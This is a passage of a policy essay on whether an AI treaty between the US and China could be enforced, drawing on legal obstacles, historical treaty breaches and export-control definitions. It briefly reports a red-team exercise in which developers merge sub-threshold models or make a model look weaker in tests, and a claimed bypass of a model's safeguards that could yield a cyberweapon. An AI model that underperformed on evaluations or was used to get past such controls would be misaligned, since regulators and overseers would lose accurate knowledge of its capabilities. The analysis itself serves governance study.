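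Beijing also gives companies instructions. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Days later, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The phrase "managed pluralism", which Yu uses in *China’s Approach to AI* (2026), suits an industry where many firms compete within limits the state can change.

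The US government also directs companies at times. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, called the order unprecedented. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, observed that the Chinese restrictions under discussion would mirror recent American ones.

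On safety, however, the White House has preferred to ask companies to act rather than require them to. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should put in place: internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

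The US government therefore controls AI companies unevenly. It has used strong powers over who may receive a model, but it has not claimed similar powers over how much training a company may do in the United States, which a treaty would have to limit.

### Can Washington bind American developers?

A president can make an international agreement in several ways, and the easiest ones produce the weakest promises.

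| Route | Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved 74 to 26 in 1997 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | Interim agreement on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, 1972 |
| Agreement by the president alone | No one else | Paris climate agreement, 2016 |

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 1920 the Treaty of Versailles won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 in favour and 51 against. An AI treaty that gave up an American lead would probably face at least as much opposition.

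A president can make an executive agreement without Senate approval, but the next president can drop it. The United States joined the Paris agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval doesn't fully prevent this, because presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A 1961 law also requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a cap on training commercial AI models would count, but opponents would argue that it does.

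The US government would then have to apply the promise to private companies. Congress must usually pass a law before American courts will enforce an arms treaty against a business. It took 18 months after the Senate vote to pass the law for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors did not visit a commercial American plant until 2000. A president who tried to skip this step might lose in court. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

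Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments generally lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate private AI models or compel companies to disclose information about them. Congress could supply that legal authority. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, in addition to speed limits. Such a law would give Washington much of the domestic oversight it needs to comply with an international agreement, even if Congress passed it for other reasons.

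#### Searching private premises

Inspectors would also need a right to enter. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho businessman refused to admit a workplace safety inspector, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The government can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime if it selects sites by neutral criteria, so the requirement delays inspections more than it prevents them.

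Sudden inspections prompted by suspicion are harder. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a criminal search warrant for any such inspection that a site's owner opposed. The government would have to convince a judge that it had probable cause, perhaps using intelligence it did not want to reveal. Congress might make this easier by licensing large data centres, with inspection as a condition of the licence. Courts already allow searches without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms dealing.

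#### Antitrust law

American law may also prevent companies from slowing down together before a treaty exists. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could fall under it, whatever the companies' motives.

In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

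On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what customers pay for. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. They want an injunction and triple damages.

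Executives who publicly support an idea have not necessarily agreed to carry it out, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But the threat of triple damages could still make company lawyers cautious about joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety, and more room to do so than the debate about a waiver suggests.

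Others distrust the request itself. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse". After companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A slowdown would suit companies already in the lead, so the suspicion is reasonable even if the safety concerns are sincere.

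Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to a treaty than to a voluntary pact. If Congress ordered every developer to stay below a limit, developers would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a private agreement. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The lawsuit therefore mainly threatens the second of Amodei's three steps, in which companies coordinate before governments do.

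### Can Beijing bind Chinese developers?

China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies treaties. No independent court could strike down an order to stop a training run. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules that require security assessments for influential services.

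But the Chinese government does not always succeed in enforcing its orders. It banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the ban is a useful comparison for a limit on AI training because both activities use large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which uses miners' internet addresses to estimate where they are, put China's share of the world's mining at nearly half in April 2021, zero in July and August, and 22 per cent in September. The centre suspected that many miners had never stopped and had temporarily hidden behind foreign addresses. Miners can also spread their chips over many small sites, which would be harder for a company training a frontier model.

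Something similar could happen with AI, according to a critique of *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI. The plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent national regulators would enforce it, with powers to stop training runs, withdraw licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Such regulators might not be possible in China, according to the critique, which was a red-team exercise to find ways the plan could fail there.

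Chinese regulators answer to the Party, and powerful ministries and companies can pressure them. The regulators might follow the treaty at first, then overlook an under-reported training run or a test in which a developer made its model look weaker than it was. These concessions could accumulate until a company was close to superintelligence and its regulator either did not know or was helping it.

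Local officials have their own reasons to overlook violations, because growth and prestige advance their careers. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They changed their behaviour only after the central government sent its own inspectors. A city that hosted a leading AI company might likewise protect it by delaying inspections or controlling what inspectors saw.

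Companies could also evade a compute limit on their own. In the red-team exercise, a laboratory trains several models, each below the threshold, and later merges them into a more capable one. Its internal review board approves the paperwork, and the regulator never learns that the models were merged. American companies could try this too, but according to the exercise, weaker liability and less predictable law would make it more likely in China.

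The exercise's proposed remedies assume that China will not create regulators independent of the Party, so they rely on technical competence, inspectors from the central government and international verification. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some facilities alongside Chinese bodies that operate within Party-led ministries. The exercise also suggests using the Party committees inside technology companies to enforce the rules, though the committees would help only while the leadership wanted to comply.

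This complicates the sceptics' argument that courts bind American companies while nothing comparable binds Chinese ones. Beijing could probably order a halt faster than Washington. But it would be weaker at checking that officials and companies obeyed, and no domestic institution could force the leadership to keep its promise.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a command economy hiding a treaty breach. It violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that formally look after the treaty. The convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system.

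By then the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It also made some vaccines and other medical products, which gave it a genuine reason to buy fermenters and employ microbiologists. The weapons programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

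State control helped at every stage. The government could fund the laboratories without private investors or published accounts. It decided where scientists worked, who could visit their towns and what newspapers printed. Many employees knew only their own part of the programme, and some believed they were working on defence against American biological weapons.

The Soviet biological weapons program was almost exposed in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was not part of Biopreparat's network and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, seized hospital records. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later,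 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

Western governments learned the programme's true scale from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik's defection.

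The comparison with AI is limited because a biological weapons laboratory is much smaller than a frontier data centre, and the convention gave inspectors no right to look for such laboratories. The case is strong evidence that a closed state can keep a large illegal programme going under a weak treaty, but weaker evidence about a treaty with regular inspections.

### The banned gas from eastern China

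A more recent Chinese case involved private companies, and there is no public evidence that Beijing planned it. The case concerned CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased it out, and developing countries, including China, were due to stop producing it by 2010.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, and old foam and refrigerators leak the gas too slowly to explain the rise, so someone was probably making it illegally.

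Measurements from remote stations could not identify the country. Matt Rigby and colleagues (2019) therefore used two stations closer to the source, one on the South Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They used changes in the wind and the concentration of the gas to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei, the same two provinces whose officials had interfered with pollution monitoring. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

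Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies and closed illegal production sites. In a later study, Sunyoung Park and colleagues showed that emissions fell quickly.

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | About 7,200 tonnes a year |
| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 tonnes a year |
| 2019 | About 5,000 tonnes |

The breach lasted about six years, much less time than the Soviet one, and ended soon after foreign scientists published the evidence. Beijing had little reason to defend it, since foam companies kept the savings while the government took the blame. The state's power to close factories helped enforce the treaty once the leadership decided to use it.

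The case also shows that private firms can break a treaty under a strong one-party state, as the red-team exercise predicts AI companies would. But the gas drifted across a border to instruments that China did not control. Model training releases no comparable substance that drifts abroad, so foreign governments would depend more on access granted by China to detect violations.

### Evasion and secrecy in open countries

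Democracies also protect their secrets from inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and narrows the range of chemical mixtures that companies must declare.

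Supporters of the convention warned that other countries could copy these exemptions. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had to use the power to refuse one. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. The exemption did not conceal a stockpile, but if a president had refused an inspection, outsiders could not have known whether he was protecting a company's secret or an illegal weapon.

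The United States objected even more strongly to inspections for biological weapons. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits by inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would fail to catch cheats while putting national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had feared that inspectors would learn about their microbes and production methods. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

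Less than two months later, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce biological agents but made only harmless substitutes. American officials described the work as defensive and legal, but several arms control experts thought some of it violated the convention. The projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and journalists exposed them within a few years. They still show that an open government can hide treaty-related work while arguing against inspections.

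AI companies would have stronger reasons than drug companies to keep inspectors out, because a stolen copy of a model's weights would give a competitor the entire product. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through an international agreement. The two governments would have similar objections to inspectors, even though they rule very differently.

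Weimar Germany went beyond protecting secrets and broke a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament as a precedent for Chinese cheating, but that rearmament began under an elected government with a parliament and a largely free press. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks, submarines and poison gas. From 1925 the army trained pilots at a secret base in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, and later tested tanks and gas at other Soviet sites. The navy financed a front company in the Netherlands that continued to design submarines.

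Openness did expose some of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The government fell the next day. But the Allied inspectors left Germany the following month, and the flying school stayed open until 1933. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of treason for publishing an article about the secret air force.

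A free press made the German breaches easier to discover, but it did not stop them, because much of the public resented the treaty and other governments had lost interest in enforcing it. Whistleblowers at an American AI company might face a milder version of the same problem if voters believed a treaty was helping China win.

### What statistical studies show

Single cases cannot show which kind of country cheats more often. Political scientists have compared many countries, but mostly on promises about alliances, money and human rights, where a breach would rarely decide the balance of power.

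Studies of democracies reach conflicting results even on the single subject of alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other countries to break their promises to allies when war came. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less reliable allies, and argued that changes in public preferences and leadership make their promises harder to keep. Both effects could matter for AI treaties, since voters may punish a leader who breaks a treaty but may also elect a successor who promised to leave it.

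Beth Simmons (2000) studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which members give up certain restrictions on foreign payments. She found that countries with a strong rule of law tended to comply more, but democracy by itself did not improve compliance. This partly supports the sceptics' emphasis on courts, and suggests that elections and courts have different effects, which a simple comparison between democracies and dictatorships would not separate.

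Governments choose which treaties to sign, which complicates all such studies. Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined Simmons's evidence and concluded that the countries that accepted the rule already differed from those that did not, so the legal commitment explained less of their compliance than it seemed to. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that many treaties have high compliance because they require little more than governments would have done anyway. The present agreements on AI also require little change.

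Dictatorships also differ from one another. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks (2014) found that personalist regimes, in which one leader faces few checks from a party or army, were much more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons. If the same pattern holds for AI, the balance of power within China's leadership may matter more to a treaty than whether the country is a democracy.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of state ownership from that of political repression, which is hard to do because almost every command economy has also been a one-party dictatorship. Taiwan is a partial test because it was a dictatorship with a largely market economy for decades. It had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but secretly worked towards a nuclear weapon. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme, passed information to American intelligence and left for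 the United States in January 1988. Washington then forced Taiwan to close the programme.

Taiwan and Weimar Germany both cheated on treaties without having command economies. State ownership still makes some kinds of concealment easier, because officials can assign money, buildings and staff to a project without persuading investors. A public American company has to disclose large investments to its shareholders, and a private one has to persuade its backers to pay for them. These checks would not apply if the government ran the project itself. The United States already funds secret military and intelligence work through classified budgets, and it could fund a hidden AI programme the same way.

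## Can AI be classified tightly enough for a rule to hold?

A secret AI programme breaks a treaty only if the treaty covers what the programme is doing. If two governments can honestly disagree about whether a model is over the limit, a government that cheats can pretend to disagree, and the others will struggle to justify a penalty. In the earlier formula, a loose description of what the treaty covers lowers p, because discovering a programme deters no one unless the other governments can show that it is a breach. Export control officials have the most practice at writing tight descriptions, having tried to do so for software for decades and for AI models since 2025.

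### How an export control list works

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of civilian goods that also have military uses. Each entry has a number and a technical description. Entry 3A090, for example, covers certain advanced chips. An exporter finds the entry that matches its product, then checks a chart to see whether shipping it to a given country requires a licence. The same product may need no licence for Canada, need one for India, and have almost no chance of getting one for Iran. Goods that match no entry usually need no licence, unless the exporter knows, or the government has warned it, that the buyer or the use is dangerous. The rules mostly don't cover published material, such as a textbook or a free program that anyone can download.

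China's list of controlled technologies works in much the same way. Chinese officials have proposed the code 266505X for certain AI agents. According to a translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, 26 is the year, 65 is the industry, 05 is the place in the sequence, and X means that exports are restricted. A J would mean that they are prohibited.

Lists of controlled goods work well for machine tools but badly for software. An inspector can measure how precisely a machine tool cuts, the measurement will still be right in ten years, and selling one tool does not create another. Anyone can copy a program for free and send it abroad in seconds. The same program may protect a bank or a spy, and a description of what counts as powerful software can be out of date within a few years.

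### Earlier attempts to control software

#### Encryption

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, but copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with illegal export, and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully mail overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from them.

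The exemption for published material also led to a court case. The State Department had told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish a short encryption program. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. In January 2000 the government stopped requiring licences for most published encryption code anyway.

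The technical description also became outdated. For much of the 1990s, American companies could export encryption products easily only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used borrowed computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke another in three and a half hours.

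The export controls on encryption did have some effect. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave most foreign customers a version with weaker encryption for years, because the government could easily find and penalize an established company. Encryption is still on the US export control list, but with many exceptions. The 2025 text, for example, explains why an exercise bike with a built-in web browser is not covered.

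#### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, that decide by consensus what their export control lists should cover. In December 2013, after Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run commands.

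Security researchers use the same techniques to find flaws and warn the owners. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences to share information about bugs with its own staff and with outsiders. The department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to attacks. The American rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, even though everyone involved broadly agreed on the aim and no member was as determined to obstruct the agreement as a rival in an AI race might be.

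#### Software for satellite images

In January 2020 the Commerce Department adopted a very narrow rule on exports of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The rule covered only software with four listed features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The description was precise enough that few companies could be unsure whether it applied to them, but the rule was easy to avoid because it didn't cover a program that did the same job from typed commands.

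The Wassenaar entry was broad enough to restrict the people it was meant to protect. A competent programmer could write software that fell outside the satellite entry because it was so narrow.

### The American entry for model weights

A week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added AI models to the Commerce Department's export control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and could generally expect a refusal unless the destination was one of 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

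The Bureau chose to control the weights because anyone who stole them could run the model and strip out its safeguards. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world, and controlling them would have achieved nothing.

#### Counting the operations

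The entry includes a method of counting. During training, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program corrects it. A model with N parameters that trains on D pieces of text, called tokens, therefore takes about

6 × N × D operations.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. This matches Meta's reported figure and is well under the threshold.

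The Bureau also tried to cover distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a small model on the answers of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The small model would count as having used slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations and would need a licence.

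This closes an obvious gap, but it is hard to apply. No one can reliably tell from a model's finished weights where its training data came from, so officials would depend on the developer's records. And a company that distilled a rival's model without permission would not know how much compute the rival had used.

#### The exemption for published models

Entry 4E091 did not cover published model weights. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies and independent safety researchers, for example, rely on models they can download.

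A company could also build on a published model without a licence if it kept the additional training within a limit. The entry itself set that limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, but the explanation printed before it gave 2 × 10^25. A developer between the two figures could have argued either that it needed a licence or that it didn't. In a domestic rule, a court or a correction would settle the matter, but under a treaty, two rival governments might each insist on the version that suited them.

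The most unusual provision exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable open model. The Bureau reasoned that no adversary would bother to steal a closed model if it could download a better one. The compute threshold for control would rise whenever someone, in any country, released a sufficiently good open model.

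Suppose an American company has a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so it needs a licence to send the weights abroad. A Chinese company then publishes a model with 2 trillion parameters, all of them in use throughout training, and 40 trillion tokens of training data. Training it took about

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 operations.

American officials test the Chinese model and conclude that a developer using the best published methods could match it with 4 × 10^26 operations. The control line rises to that figure. The American model is now below the line, so its owner no longer needs a licence under 4E091, although the model has not changed. The allowance for building on published models also rises, to a quarter of the new line, or 10^26 operations, which was the original threshold for control.

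If the officials had decided that 2 × 10^26 was enough to match the Chinese model, the American one would have remained subject to controls. Their decision depends on which benchmarks they use and which training methods they count as published.

The Chinese company Moonshot made a large release of this kind on 27 July 2026, when it uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the model had ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of coding. The American government was not enforcing the entry, so no official had to work out which closed models the release would free from it. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the framework. It formally did so only on 19 November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and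 Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

A limit that rises when more capable models are published makes sense for export controls, which exist to keep an advantage, because withholding something everyone already has preserves no advantage. In a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities, such a limit would be self-defeating, because any country could raise it for everyone by publishing a model above it.

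### China's draft list

The AI export controls that China proposed in October 2026 also take the form of a list. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register in the meantime. Rong Zhihui (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

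- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first test is the same threshold Washington chose 21 months earlier. Two rivals can evidently arrive at the same number without negotiating, which is mildly encouraging for a treaty. However, each was deciding what to withhold from others rather than what to give up itself.

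It is hard to find a measure that is both easy to check and meaningful, as the other two tests, parameter count and training compute, illustrate. Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, but finding out how much compute went into training them requires the developer's records. The parameter count is a poor guide to compute because many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, so its main training run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters but took more than ten times as much compute.

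A top-ten test does not go out of date, but its result depends on who does the ranking, and a model can drop off the list because a competitor released something better. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but, at 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small for the second test. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion. All four models except ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, benefit from the exemption for published technology.

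The draft is even more precise about AI agents. One test covers systems that can split a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy and complete at least 90 per cent of the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once. The result of the first test depends on the tasks used, because a system that completes 90 per cent of the steps in booking a holiday may complete far fewer in breaking into a network. The thresholds may also go out of date quickly. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary outlet, reported that some of the technical criteria kept changing during the drafting to keep up with the industry. The ministry told the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, 2026) that it would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated.

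The draft is most lenient toward open release. Technology that is already public is exempt, and a company that wants to release restricted AI technology openly can use easier options such as an automatic licence, according to Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua. A company that wants to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers generally needs an ordinary licence. The draft is therefore stricter about supplying a model to one foreign customer than about releasing it to everyone. This suits China's policy of encouraging open models, but it would not stop a dangerous model from spreading.

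### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

With 4E091 out of use, the American government had no working definition of a dangerous model when it decided in June 2026 that two models were dangerous. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

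The two sides disagreed about the danger, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

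The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Egan notes that the department had regularly used such "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip technology to specific buyers in China. The second power is tied to a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

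#### Is answering a prompt an export?

A person who uses a model over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, which stay on the company's computers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might have been controlling.

| What the order controls | How well it fits export law | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, since they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users |
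| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer helps someone to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software | Users who obtain such answers |
| All use of the model | Poorly, since the law has not usually covered remote use of software | Every foreign user |

The order appeared to take the broadest view. But the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

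Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines distillation as the government's best argument. If a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions and train its own model on the answers, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds a close parallel in existing law. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of laborious copying is probably not enough to make access an export.

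On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June, according to *The Wrong Lever*, a newsletter essay by adakonig. The withdrawal left the legal question open.

Xie and Huang report that China has since drafted rules under which foreigners who use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface are not receiving an export of its technology. A treaty that limited transfers of dangerous AI would need one definition of a transfer, but in 2026 the United States and China took opposite positions on this kind of remote use, the most common case.

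#### A tight rule without a principle

The order was clear because it named the two products, but it covered only those two. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked the department whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether it had tested them all against the same standard. Without a standard, a developer cannot tell whether its next model will be legal, and other governments cannot tell whether an order is meant to protect safety or to punish a company.

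CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order also harmed cyber defenders, who had been using the models to protect networks. The Wassenaar entry had caused the same difficulty. Such an order also works only on closed models, adakonig argues, since no one can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. A treaty that listed models by name would have a further weakness, because a government could not name a secret model that it did not know existed.

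### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Compute remains the most popular alternative to naming products. Governments have written compute thresholds into several laws, and the draft treaties discussed earlier rely on them too. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, the figure does not depend on a choice of test, and large amounts of compute cost too much for a company to use by accident. But governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only loosely linked to that, for several reasons.

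The best-known problem with a fixed computing threshold is that better methods let developers train stronger models without crossing it. The Scher draft tries to address this by restricting research. A model can also improve after its training ends. Since 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer. This takes more computing per question but adds nothing to the training total that 4E091 counted. Software that lets a model use tools, check its work or divide a job among many copies of itself can also improve results without adding to that total. Two organisations with identical weights may therefore have systems with very different capabilities.

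Compute also doesn't indicate what subject a model has learned. A small model that specialises in biology might be more useful for designing a pathogen than a much larger one that writes advertisements. Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore set two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The thousandfold difference shows how much the right threshold depends on the danger. A government would need a separate threshold for each danger it could think of, and would still miss those it hadn't anticipated.

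Finally, a developer that wants to avoid regulation can stay just below the threshold or divide its training among several models and combine them, as in the red-team exercise on China.

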